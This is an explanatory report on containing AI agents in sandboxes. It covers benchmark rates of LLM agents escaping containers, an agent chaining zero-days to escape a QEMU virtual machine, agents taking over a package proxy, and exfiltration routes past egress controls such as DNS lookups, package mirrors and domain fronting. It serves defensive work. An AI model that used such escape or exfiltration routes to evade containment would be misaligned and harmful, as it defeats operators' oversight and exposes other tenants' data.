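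Shared components also make the count misleading. A KVM flaw is recorded as a Linux flaw, but it can expose QEMU, Firecracker and Kata Containers at once because all three normally rely on KVM. The NVIDIA flaw, by contrast, matters only on hosts that give containers a GPU. Some flaws are missing from the count. Dinaburg's agent used a libslirp bug that had no CVE number and a kernel bug whose fix nobody had recognised as a security fix.

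Attributing an incident to a single cause can be misleading. SC Media UK describes the Linux flaw as letting an agent break out of a virtual machine onto a Mac. A Mac does not run the Linux kernel, so the flaw must have given the agent control inside its virtual machine, and the agent must have used something else to reach the Mac. The researchers at Accomplish AI who found the problem advise users to restrict which folders the agent can reach, which suggests that the folders shared with the Mac were part of the route. If so, the attack relied on both a code flaw and a permissive setting, and fixing either might have stopped it.

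### SandboxEscapeBench

An experiment can measure how often an agent succeeds when a weakness is present, which the record cannot show. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this, built at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and released in March 2026. Each task puts an agent in a container inside a virtual machine. To pass, the agent must submit a secret phrase stored in a file in the virtual machine but outside the container. An agent that gets out of the container is still inside the virtual machine, so the researchers can run the test safely.

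All 18 tasks contain a weakness that security researchers had already documented. Four concern Kubernetes, eight the software that runs containers, and six the kernel. A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5, mainly by how long a professional would need, and two more experts rated them separately and broadly agreed. The three tasks at level 1 are obvious misconfigurations that should take under ten minutes. Level 2 has three tasks, level 3 has seven, level 4 has two and level 5 has three. A professional might need one to two hours for a level 5 task.

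The first round covered nine models: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI; Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic; and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had five attempts at every task, and each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Seven of the planned 810 runs did not finish. The researchers told the agents that they were in a container and that their goal was to escape, but not which weakness had been planted.

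GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped in about half of their runs. At level 3, both succeeded 40% of the time (95% confidence interval 26% to 56%), and no model succeeded at levels 4 and 5. For their overall rates to be near 50%, the two models must have escaped in nearly every run at levels 1 and 2. Each model made only 25 attempts at levels 4 and 5, five at each of five tasks. By the statistical method the researchers used elsewhere, zero successes in that many attempts is still compatible with a true escape rate as high as 13%.

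Within about two months of publication, newer models had surpassed these results. Marchand and colleagues gave four of them the same tasks with a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original limit. The newer models' rates in the table below are calculated from the number of failures in each model's 90 runs.

| Model | Token limit per run | Runs that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
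| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. In all 14 failed runs, the sandbox stopped working, usually because the agent broke it while trying to exploit it. The benchmark can therefore no longer distinguish Mythos Preview from a more capable model. Part of the improvement came from the larger token limit, since success in the first round rose steadily as agents used more tokens.

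Scores on this test also depend on whether a model refuses or gives up early. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that later training may have weakened its skills as an agent. However, it gave up before reaching its token limit in 92% of its failures, and in almost half of its runs it wrote something resembling a refusal. Operators can't rely on this behavior for protection, because a hostile customer can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Cost doesn't offer much protection either. Many first-round runs cost around a dollar, and an agent that succeeds at a task 40% of the time would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

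The percentages assume that the host has the weakness. The kernel flaws date from 2016 to 2022, and a properly maintained host has none of them. If, hypothetically, 1% of an operator's hosts had a weakness like those in the benchmark, an agent that succeeds half the time would escape from 0.5% of hosts, and one that succeeds 84% of the time would escape from 0.84%. If the operator cut the share of weak hosts to 0.1%, the better agent would escape from only 0.084%. Careful maintenance would matter far more in this example than the difference between the two agents.

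Careful maintenance is difficult, though. While developing the benchmark, the researchers found that models had reached the secret phrase by four unintended routes. Two relied on publicly known default logins that the researchers had left active in the surrounding virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to use a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it.

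### The Trail of Bits test

SandboxEscapeBench left open whether an agent could also escape a virtual machine. *Watching GLM 5.2 Escape QEMU* (Provos, 2026) described a Chinese model doing so in June, and Dinaburg's experiment followed in August. Dinaburg works at Trail of Bits, a security company that runs a project with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Through that project, Dinaburg had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, and told it to read a file on the host of a QEMU virtual machine. The host was Dinaburg's own development computer, running Debian 12, an older but still supported Linux release.

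The first attempt took about an hour. The agent found that the host lacked the fix for Januscape, which researchers had disclosed a few weeks earlier, and wrote its own exploit because nobody had published one. The exploit froze the host instead of giving the agent access. Dinaburg counts this as an escape because he has no doubt the agent would have succeeded after some revision, but the test produced two completed escapes and one crash.

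Dinaburg then installed the latest kernel that Debian 12 offered. The agent still got out through libslirp, combining its known flaw with the bug that had no CVE number. The libslirp developers had fixed both, but Debian 12 still shipped a version without the fixes. So Dinaburg downloaded the newest versions of QEMU and libslirp and built QEMU with only the features the test needed.

The agent took much longer to escape this third setup, working for roughly 12 hours with very little guidance. It found a printing service on the host with a known, unpatched flaw, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what individual programs may do, stopped it from completing the attack. It eventually escaped by combining four flaws, three of them zero-days. CyberInsider places one in QEMU, one in libslirp and two in KVM. The QEMU flaw was in the feature for old versions of Windows, which remained after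 Dinaburg tried to strip the program down. According to a reader's comment on *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026), a QEMU maintainer responded that the feature "should be retired".

Dinaburg concludes that developers can no longer count on an ordinary virtual machine to contain a highly capable agent. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) likewise calls traditional virtual machines inadequate for such agents. The experiment supports this conclusion for a general-purpose virtual machine on a fairly ordinary Linux computer, but it is weaker evidence about a commercial sandbox host.

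It involved one machine and one run at each stage, so it gives no success rate. The agent also started on the host and connected to the virtual machine from there, because Dinaburg expected the virtual machine to crash. From the host, the agent could easily learn exactly which software the host was running, whereas a tenant would have to infer that from inside the sandbox. Dinaburg thought that checking the final exploit would reveal any cheating. When the host froze, Dinaburg restarted it and the agent carried on. On a commercial service, the crash would have disrupted other tenants and probably prompted an investigation.

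Dinaburg had also turned off the kernel's protections against processor side channels. This probably affected the result less than it might seem, because the agent tried to read the host's memory through the hardware but the method was too unreliable, and none of the four flaws in the final escape was in the hardware.

These conditions helped the agent less because it didn't need the target machine throughout. QEMU and Linux are open source, so a hostile customer could have an agent develop an exploit on a private copy, restart that copy as often as necessary, and rent a sandbox only for the final attempt. The customer would still have to guess the provider's software versions and settings correctly. The test may also understate what agents can do now, because OpenAI has since released stronger models. tl;dr sec's *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers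 vs LLMs* describes one of these, GPT-6 Astra, as "more than just incrementally better" than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous generation's general-purpose model.

### Smaller boundaries under attack

Dinaburg also ran the agent against Firecracker. The agent froze the host again, through kernel flaws that Linux developers had already fixed, but did not escape. Dinaburg called Firecracker "a substantially harder target" and thought the agent might have succeeded with more time. The result is consistent with Firecracker's design, which removes most of the devices and old features where QEMU's flaws tend to occur. But this was a single attempt, and the agent could still reach faulty kernel code and freeze the host.

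Vercel depends on that kernel code because it runs its customers' sandboxes in Firecracker microVMs. On 3 October, its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed that the researcher Paulos Yibelo had found a KVM zero-day through the company's reward programme. Yibelo described it as a complete escape from a virtual machine to full control of the host. Antipov (2026) pointed out in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* that Firecracker had withstood a similar test a month before. In a later post, *Firecracker VM Escape*, Yibelo demonstrated the escape on a Firecracker host.

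The flaw was in KVM, not Firecracker's own code, so Firecracker's small size and its jailer offered no protection. When the news broke, Firerun listed what other providers would need to know, including whether exploiting the flaw required a particular processor or administrator rights inside the virtual machine. Even if it required administrator rights, few operators of agent sandboxes would be reassured, because they often give tenants those rights so that agents can install software.

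The reported reward was $50,000, the most Vercel had offered for a single finding, which suggests that the company considered such an escape rare and valuable. Escapes may become more common if agents can do much of the searching.

AI models can also help break language-level boundaries. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber helped its staff find two unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Together, the flaws defeated V8's heap sandbox, an inner layer meant to stop a memory error in one part of the engine from spreading to the rest of the process. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google. A browser has further layers around that process, but a platform that runs several tenants' code in one V8 process may have no other barrier between tenants.

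### Patch delay

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws faster, which should help in the long run. In the meantime, publishing a fix for open-source software also shows attackers where the flaw was, and every host remains exposed until its operator installs the fix. With Januscape, operators had a few weeks between disclosure and the agent's attempt, but the agent needed only about an hour to build an exploit. Attackers may now need much less time after a disclosure than many operators take to update their hosts.

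Suppose five serious flaws in the host's software become public each year, and the operator takes 30 days to install each fix. If those periods don't overlap, the hosts have a publicly known, unpatched flaw for 150 days a year, or 41% of the time. Cutting the delay to two days reduces this to 10 days, or about 3%.

An operator that relies on a Linux distribution for fixes can't control part of the delay. Distributions such as Debian 12 keep old versions of programs for stability and copy selected security fixes into them. This works only if someone recognises that a fix concerns security, and nobody had done so for two of the bugs that Dinaburg's agent used. Dinaburg now considers a rapidly updated distribution a requirement, although newer software changes more often and may introduce new bugs.

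Faster patching does nothing against a zero-day, so Trail of Bits also recommends removing unneeded devices, starting each task in a fresh sandbox, limiting how long agents run and monitoring them closely. A time limit would have hindered an agent that needed 12 hours on the target, but would do little against an attacker who arrived with a finished exploit. Monitoring may be useful because failed attempts are often conspicuous. Dinaburg's agent froze its host repeatedly, and even Mythos Preview broke its sandbox in about one run in six. An operator that treats an unexplained host crash as a possible attack, and checks which tenants were on the machine, might catch an attacker before a later attempt succeeds.

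## How far can damage spread when a boundary fails?

An intruder who escapes a sandbox gains access to its host, and the resulting harm depends mostly on what the operator has made reachable from there. A host may hold other customers' sandboxes and passwords for internal services, and it may be connected to the software that manages every other host. The operator can change all of this without altering the sandbox boundary.

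### What lies past the boundary

An intruder with full control of a host can normally read the memory and files of every sandbox on it, unless the sandboxes run in confidential virtual machines. Modal's figures imply perhaps ten to fifty sandboxes per host, but platforms that use language-level isolation pack tenants much more tightly. Cloudflare lets tens of thousands of tenants share one process on Workers, its service for running JavaScript, and acknowledges that a single flaw allowing code to read that process's memory could leak data between them.

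Sometimes an intruder can affect neighbours without controlling the host. Containers on the same host share the kernel's page cache, which holds copies of recently read files in memory. In 2026, the security company Xint described a kernel flaw that let code in one container alter a cached file that other containers were using. The containers only needed to share one image layer. The copy on disk stayed unchanged, so a disk scan would have missed the tampering. MicroVMs avoid this sharing because each guest kernel keeps its own cache.

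Damage can also spread through the host's own credentials. A host needs a password or token to fetch images and receive work, so it holds one or can request one. In 2024, the cloud security company Wiz uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face and used it to run commands in the container that served the model. From there, Wiz could get the host's identity from the cloud provider, which gave it the host's rights in the surrounding cluster, a group of hosts managed together. It could then list the cluster's workloads and read secrets. A common insecure default setting allowed this, so Wiz didn't need a kernel flaw.

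Every cluster has a management interface that starts, stops and inspects workloads. Hosts need some access to it, but usually only enough to run the work assigned to them. Anyone with administrator rights to the interface can run commands in any container in the cluster, so an attacker who takes over one host and finds a token with too many rights can take over all the others.

Damage can also spread to sandboxes started later, through image stores and shared caches. If an intruder alters an image, every sandbox that later starts from it will run the intruder's code, including on hosts the intruder never reached. Wiz found this weakness in the Hugging Face service that builds customers' applications. Its image store accepted changes from any customer's build, so one customer could have overwritten another's images.

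Monitoring systems also collect data from every tenant. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates companies renting out GPUs, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes a provider whose dashboard was meant to show each tenant only its own machines, but the key it used gave access to every tenant's logs and performance data, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency.

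Damage can spread furthest from the control plane, which spans clusters and often stores customers' secrets to pass to sandboxes. An intruder there can harm even customers who have nothing running at the time.

Intruders don't have to cross these circles in order. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes an attack on SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models, that began with an ordinary customer account. The researchers got around the network restrictions on their container by using two configuration options that SAP had not blocked. Several services on the internal network required no password, including one that could install software on the cluster, which Wiz used to become cluster administrator. Wiz could then read customers' keys for other cloud services and alter SAP's own images. Wiz argues that stronger protection on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a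 minor incident. SAP fixed the flaws, but Wiz bypassed its first patch, and the full repair took almost four months.

### One flaw, different damage

*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025), presented at the Black Hat security conference, showed what a single flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit exposed on two commercial platforms. The flaw, CVE-2024-0132, gave a malicious container access to the host's files. On Replicate, which runs AI models for customers, those files included the password to a central queue that carried requests to other customers' models and their responses. An attacker could have read or changed both, even for private models.

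On DigitalOcean's Paperspace, the host's files included powerful Kubernetes credentials. With these, the researchers could list more than 700 hosts and read customers' secrets, including credentials for the stores that held their images. An attacker could then have taken source code and models. Both platforms used the same container software, so the difference in damage came from what each had left on its hosts.

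Azure Container Instances, Microsoft's service for running customers' containers, is an even closer comparison because researchers escaped from it twice in 2021 through the same old flaw. Microsoft gave each customer a separate virtual machine, so escaping a container should not have given access to other customers. *Finding Azurescape*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how this protection failed.

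Escaping the container was easy because Microsoft was using a version of the container software from October 2016. The researchers found no other customer on their virtual machine. But whenever a customer asked Azure to run a command in their container, a management service sent the virtual machine an access token along with the request. The virtual machine did not need the token, which was valid for running commands in any container in the cluster, including the management interface's own container. The researchers could use it to take over the cluster, which had about 120 virtual machines running around 100 customer workloads.

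Microsoft stopped sending the token. Unit 42 then found that it could make the same management service run a command in the wrong container, and Microsoft fixed that too. Unit 42 knows of no attacker who exploited either flaw.

In November 2021, other researchers found that some containers on the service still ran the old software, and they used the same escape. It had earlier exposed about 100 workloads, but this time the researchers reached no other customer. *Azure Container Instances Escape* (2022) attributes this to Azure's use of a separate machine for each account. Microsoft updated the software while the researchers were still looking for a way into the cluster, so they cannot rule out that one existed.

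### Calculating the blast radius

Suppose an operator has 20,000 live sandboxes across four clusters, with 50 hosts in each cluster and 100 sandboxes on each host. An intruder who takes over one host exposes 99 sandboxes besides their own. Taking over the whole cluster raises this to 4,999, and all four clusters to 19,999.

Let q1 be the probability that an intruder on one host can take over its cluster, and q2 the probability that an intruder who controls one cluster can take over the rest. The cluster adds 4,900 sandboxes to the first 99, and the other three clusters add 15,000 more. The expected number of other sandboxes exposed is therefore:

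99 + 4,900 × q1 + 15,000 × q1 × q2

If q1 and q2 are both 0.1, the expected damage is 99 + 490 + 150 = 739. If better host credentials reduce q1 to 0.01 while q2 stays at 0.1, the expected damage is 99 + 49 + 15 = 163. It falls by more than three quarters even though the boundary is as easy to break as before.

Outcomes vary widely around the average. When both probabilities are 0.1, 90% of intrusions stop at the host and expose 99 other sandboxes, 9% stop at the cluster and expose 4,999, and 1% expose all 19,999. An operator that has seen only intrusions that stop at the host could easily underestimate the risk.

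q1 and q2 are hard to estimate because researchers publish the attacks that worked. Their reports show that such takeovers are possible, but not how often attempts succeed. The number of live sandboxes is also an imperfect measure of harm, since some contain only a public code library while others hold keys to a company's entire cloud account.

### Dedicated hosts, cells and weaker credentials

If each tenant had its own host, the 99 neighbours in the example would belong to the same tenant as the failed sandbox. If that tenant had no other hosts, the expected number of other tenants' sandboxes exposed would fall from 739 to 640 when q1 is 0.1, and from 163 to 64 when q1 is 0.01. Dedicated hosts therefore reduce exposure by a larger proportion once the operator has limited what a host's credentials can do.

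Giving each tenant a dedicated host leaves capacity unused. If 1,000 tenants had 20 sandboxes each and a host could hold 100, they would fit on 200 shared hosts but need 1,000 dedicated ones, each four-fifths empty. An operator can reduce the waste by using small virtual machines as hosts, as Azure did, although tenants may then still share a physical machine. In the SemiAnalysis tests, running containers inside virtual machines limited the damage at several providers. Nanos and colleagues escaped from a container and gained full control of the surrounding virtual machine, but did not try to escape from the virtual machine.

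A cell is a group of hosts with its own management interface, credentials and image store, designed so that control of one cell gives no access to another. The table shows the same calculation for 20,000 sandboxes, divided into either four clusters or 40 cells of five hosts each.

| Assumed arrangement | q1 | q2 | Expected other sandboxes exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters of 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 739 |
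| 40 cells of 500 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 334 |
| 40 cells of 500 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 159 |
| Either arrangement | 0.1 | 1 | 2,089 |

Making cells smaller limits damage only if the cells are also independent. If an intruder who controls one cell can always take the rest, for example because one administrator password works everywhere, cell size makes no difference.

Azure had a few dozen clusters in each region, so an Azurescape attacker would have gained one cluster at a time. But the attacker could have started more containers and repeated the attack wherever they landed. Unit 42's test containers landed on several clusters. Dividing a platform into cells mainly gives the operator more time to notice an attacker who can keep renting sandboxes.

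Cells are expensive because each needs its own management servers and spare machines. Keeping one spare host per cell would add 40 hosts to the 200 in the example, or 20%, compared with 2% for one spare in each of four clusters. Staff also have to update 40 copies of everything. A customer running 50,000 sandboxes at once, which is Modal's limit, would fill 100 cells of this size, so some service above the cells would have to coordinate them.

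Operators can limit host credentials with little extra hardware. A credential could expire within minutes and allow its host to fetch only the images it is about to run and report only on its own sandboxes. Wiz recommends requiring authentication even for internal image stores and preventing containers from obtaining the host's identity. Unit 42 advises operators to send powerful tokens only to the management interface and to use tokens that stop working when their workload ends.

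Narrow credentials require engineering work and add a new way for the service to fail. A system has to issue and renew thousands of them, and when it stops working, hosts can no longer start sandboxes. A permission that is slightly too narrow can also break a legitimate job, which tempts engineers to grant broad rights and leave them in place.

### What an earlier session leaves behind

Damage can also spread from one session to the next. A sandbox reused for another user may still contain the previous user's files or a program that a hijacked agent left running. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends a new sandbox for every session. An intruder inside a short-lived sandbox has less time to work and less data to steal. But deleting the sandbox does not remove an intruder who has already reached the host, so operators also need to replace hosts regularly.

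Replacing sandboxes often makes users wait for new ones to start and forces agents to reinstall the same packages. Operators reduce the wait by keeping a warm pool of empty sandboxes that they start before customers need them. They can also restore a sandbox from a snapshot, a saved copy of its disk and sometimes its memory. In late September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that its containers started six times faster than before and introduced disk snapshots as a public test feature.

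If an operator takes a snapshot of a sandbox after a customer's code has run in it, every sandbox that starts from that snapshot may inherit the customer's secrets or an attacker's changes. A snapshot for general use should therefore come from a sandbox that has never run a customer's code or held a customer's secrets. Similarly, a sandbox from a warm pool should serve one session and never return to the pool. Sandboxes that start from the same memory snapshot also share the same initial random-number state, so the operator has to refresh that state in each sandbox before it creates an encryption key.

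Warm pools also use memory before anyone pays for it. Keeping 500 sandboxes ready with 16 GB each would reserve 8,000 GB. Overcommitting memory, as Amazon did for Lambda, reduces the amount reserved but risks a shortage when many customers arrive at once.

A new sandbox can contain old data if its storage was not wiped after earlier use. In September, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed such a flaw, which affected Cloudflare Sandboxes, a product for running untrusted code such as code written by agents. According to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk Data* (2026), deleted containers returned their disk space in 64-kilobyte blocks to a pool that many customers shared. Linux normally wipes a block before reusing it, but Cloudflare's configuration skipped this step. A new container that wrote 4 kilobytes to a block could read the remaining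 60, which might still hold an earlier customer's data.

In 18 of 24 attempts, researchers at the security firm Accomplish found leftover material, including databases, browser profiles and credential files. An attacker could not choose whose data they received, and the researchers did not demonstrate any way to alter another customer's live data. The flaw therefore exposed customers who had already deleted their containers, but the live neighbours in the worked example would have been safe from it.

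Turning wiping back on stopped the researchers' method but did not clean blocks already in use. Cloudflare also had to retire every running container's disk and clear each server's cache of prepared image layers, because new containers could inherit old data from those caches. It finished 15 days after receiving the report. Cloudflare found no sign in the disk records it had kept that anyone else had used the method. However, The Hacker News points out that the company did not say how far back those records go or when it introduced the unsafe setting.

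The flaw also shows a drawback of short-lived sandboxes. When a sandbox is deleted, its storage goes to someone else, so a platform that creates millions of sandboxes a day must wipe storage correctly millions of times a day. Wiping takes disk time, which is probably why operators are tempted to skip it.

When operators rent out whole machines, one tenant could also affect the next through the hardware. Many GPU servers contain a network card that is a small computer with its own operating system. Reinstalling the server's software doesn't change the card's software, so a previous tenant's alterations could remain. Nanos and colleagues found at least one host where a tenant could reach the card's management link. To be safe, an operator would have to close that link and reinstall the card's software between customers, which keeps an expensive machine out of service for longer.

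### Why the control plane attracts attackers

An attacker who breaks into a single host gets whatever is running there. The control plane may hold every customer's secrets, and it can send commands to every host. It also has to communicate with all of them, so it can't be completely isolated. The attack on Railway, a company that builds and hosts customers' applications, shows how an intruder can move from a host to the control plane.

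Railway ran several customers' builds on the same virtual machine. According to Railway's own *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), an attacker used an unknown flaw on 20 October to escape partially from one build. The attacker could read only some of the host's files, but one contained a credential that build servers used for internal services. Railway had intended this credential for build tasks such as storing finished images, but its job scheduler also accepted it as proof of a trusted client. This let the attacker read records of other builds, including some of their secrets.

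The same credential gave the attacker a copy of Railway's internal source code, because Railway builds some of its own services on its own platform. An alert reached an engineer six and a half hours after the escape, and Railway replaced the credential ten hours after the escape. By then the attacker could study how the whole system worked. They found another way in and were not fully out until the following morning. They obtained and decrypted secrets from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000.

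The percentage is small, but it implies that the platform has more than five million workspaces. The number affected is five times the total number of live sandboxes in the worked example. The control plane's records can cover far more customers than are running anything at a given moment. Encryption offered limited protection, because a platform that supplies readable secrets to customers' programs must be able to decrypt them, and an intruder who gains access to the decryption mechanism can use it too.

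Stolen keys are also easy to sell. Cooper and colleagues believe the attacker particularly wanted keys to AI services, and TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* attributes roughly $740,000 of unauthorised AI use to the stolen keys. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, count at least nine platforms that disclosed incidents that month, and say all the public reports describe attackers hunting for stored secrets. They traced one company's stolen key to a breached platform. Someone tested the key within 30 minutes of the theft and, some days later, used it to send about 800,000 requests to AI models in 30 hours.

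Most of these attackers may not have needed a sandbox. Three of the nine companies attributed their incidents to stolen credentials, and another suspected an outside supplier. A stronger isolation boundary would not have stopped an intruder who signed in to the control plane with a valid password. As boundaries improve, attackers will probably find such routes relatively more attractive.

Operators can reduce what an attacker gains from the control plane by storing fewer secrets in it and separating the service that decrypts them from the services that schedule work. A credential broker keeps secrets away from agents but gathers them in one place, so it needs the same protection as the control plane. Railway responded by restricting which internal services its build servers could reach. Such limits work only if the receiving services also enforce them, which Railway's scheduler had not done.

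Uncertainty about how far a breach has spread can also disrupt customers it didn't reach. During the investigation, Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, advised every Railway user to replace every secret stored on the platform. If the final estimate is right, this was only a precaution for at least 53 of every 54 workspaces. Railway also paused all deployments, so customers could not release new versions of their software while replacing their secrets. Zeabur, another of the nine platforms, is closing because of its breach.

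## Which routes lead out of a sandbox, and how are they controlled?

A hijacked agent can steal a customer's source code without escaping the virtual machine, by sending it over any network route that accepts uploads. Tuttle (2026) argues in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, on Vercel's blog, that untrusted code needs only one overlooked route to get out. On this view, the sandbox's boundary includes name servers, proxies and every permitted destination as much as the virtual machine.

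### One web request under five arrangements

When an agent runs a program that downloads a page from docs.example.com over the open internet, the program first gets the site's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the network, from a name server. This lookup system is called DNS. The program then connects to that address on port 443, the numbered channel that web servers use for encrypted traffic. One address may serve thousands of sites, so the program's opening message includes the site's name, which is sent in plain text. The server replies with a certificate that proves its identity. Once the two sides have agreed on encryption keys, the program sends the request itself, which contains the page's path, the site's name again, and any password or other data. The reply returns over the same connection.

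An operator can also leave the internet open but have a firewall block a list of addresses or ports. The request to docs.example.com still goes through. *Sandbox isolation and network access*, from the security company Dreadnode, describes running agents in E2B sandboxes, whose network blocks the address ranges reserved for private networks. This keeps agents away from common internal addresses and from the cloud metadata address, where a cloud server can obtain its own credentials, but doesn't block any public sites.

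A domain allowlist restricts traffic by domain name. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, where an agent with administrator rights inside the microVM cannot switch it off. The firewall applies the allowlist to name lookups, so a program that tries to reach an unlisted site normally fails at the lookup. For a listed site such as docs.example.com, the firewall reads the site's name in the connection's opening message, checks both the name and the address, and passes the traffic along without decrypting it.

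To filter encrypted requests by their contents, a proxy has to decrypt them. It presents its own certificate for the requested site, such as docs.example.com, decrypts the request, checks whether it is permitted, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. Programs would normally reject the proxy's certificate, so the operator adds the certificate authority that issued it to the ones the sandbox trusts. The proxy can then apply rules to parts of a site. Docker lets users write rules that match a request's method, path and query, so an agent can use some functions of a service and not others.

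In the strictest setup, the sandbox has no internet access, and a request for docs.example.com fails at the DNS lookup. The operator instead provides a package mirror, a local server with copies of the software packages that agents commonly install.

| Arrangement | What the operator can see | What the operator can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet | Site names, addresses, and the amount and timing of traffic | Nothing, short of disconnecting the sandbox |
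| Open, with blocked addresses or ports | The same | Connections to internal systems and to known bad addresses |
| Domain allowlist | The same, plus attempts to reach unlisted sites | Connections that name an unlisted site |
| Proxy that reads requests | The full request and reply | Single requests, judged by their path, method or content |
| No network, local mirror | Every request to the mirror | Everything except requests to the mirror |

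Even a proxy that reads traffic cannot tell whether an upload to a permitted site contains a secret if the program encrypted the file first. The proxy can still refuse all uploads to that site.

### Egress topology as a graph

An allowlist covers only the sandbox's direct connections. To find the indirect ones, an operator can draw the egress topology as a directed graph, where each node is a system and each arrow shows that one system can send data to another. A path carries information only if every service along it passes on something the sender can influence.

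An example network has five nodes: sandboxes A and B, a package mirror, a public package registry, and an attacker's server. The firewall lets A and B contact only the mirror. How far data from A can travel then depends on how the mirror and the registry behave.

| Behaviour of the mirror and registry | Furthest route from sandbox A |
|---|---|
| The mirror serves only packages loaded in advance | A → mirror |
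| The mirror fetches missing packages on request | A → mirror → registry |
| The mirror fetches on request, and the registry fetches from any address a caller names | A → mirror → registry → attacker's server |
| The mirror stores files that sandboxes upload | A → mirror → B |

A package mirror that fetches on request gives the agent a route to the internet even when the firewall works perfectly. The agent chooses the package name and the mirror passes it to the registry, so the name can carry data out. Ghosh (2026) points out in *Tracekit Box* that the public Go package proxy fetches from whatever host a package's name specifies, so an agent can use it to send data to a domain it chooses. Replies travel back along the same path, so an attacker could also use it to send the agent instructions.

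A mirror that stores files lets agents leave messages for each other. If 100 sandboxes share one, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 pairs of sender and receiver, even though each sandbox's allowlist contains only that mirror. If the sandboxes belong to 20 tenants with five each, and the operator gives every tenant separate storage, 20 × 5 × 4 = 400 pairs remain, each within a single tenant.

Routes also differ in how much data they can carry. If a package name has room for 50 bytes of hidden data, leaking a gigabyte of source code would take 20 million requests, which an operator should notice, but a 32-byte encryption key would fit in a single request. Limits on the number of requests therefore protect large collections of data much better than they protect credentials.

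The graph treats each service as if it did only what its designers intended. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) adds the case in which the agent takes control of a permitted service, as agents did with OpenAI's package proxy in July, and gains every connection that the service has. GitLab suggests four precautions for a package proxy:

- Block its administrative functions and its token-renewal function, which a program that only downloads packages never needs.
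- Let the proxy itself connect only to the registries it serves.
- Watch for unusual traffic, such as long connections, large outward transfers or repeated requests for packages that do not exist.
- Protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were open to the whole internet.

Restricting the connections the proxy itself can make probably helps most, because the restriction still holds after an agent takes over the proxy, as long as a separate firewall enforces it.

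### Why allowlists fail

The most common weakness is a permitted site that accepts uploads. Docker warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com gives agents access to everything its users have put there, and that agents could use it to leak data. Longer lists of permitted domains increase the risk. By default, GitLab's remote agents can reach little beyond GitLab's own services. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes an optional list of more than 100 recommended domains and warns that agents could use them to send data out. The list includes Amazon's S3 file-storage service, so a customer who turned the list on to install packages would also let the agent upload files to storage controlled by strangers.

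Name lookups can provide a route out of a sandbox, which is easy to forget because they look like preparation for a connection. When a program looks up a name in an attacker's domain, the request eventually reaches the attacker's name server. Both the name and the answer can contain data. TechNadu's *AWS Bedrock Sandbox Vulnerability Allows DNS bypass, No Patch Available* covers a case in Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for AI agents. Its "Sandbox" mode was supposed to prevent outside network access, but researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found that it allowed lookups, which was enough for two-way communication.

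Some settings allow name lookups that a customer might not expect. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, a sandbox limited to certain address ranges can still look up any name on the internet, even when all those ranges are private. On E2B, listing permitted domains also opens a route to Google's public name server so that programs can look the domains up. E2B says this exception covers every kind of traffic to that server and remains even if the customer blocks the server. Customers can close the route through a separate setting.

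Other failures occur because the filter relies on information from the program it restricts. The client supplies the site name in the opening message of a connection, so a program can give a permitted name there and a different one in the encrypted request that follows. This technique is called domain fronting. If one delivery network serves both sites and does not compare the names, the request reaches the forbidden site. Vercel notes that many providers reject such requests but that its firewall does not prevent them by default. A customer can have the firewall decrypt the traffic and overwrite the second name. It can also permit only specific hostnames that share no infrastructure with other people's sites.

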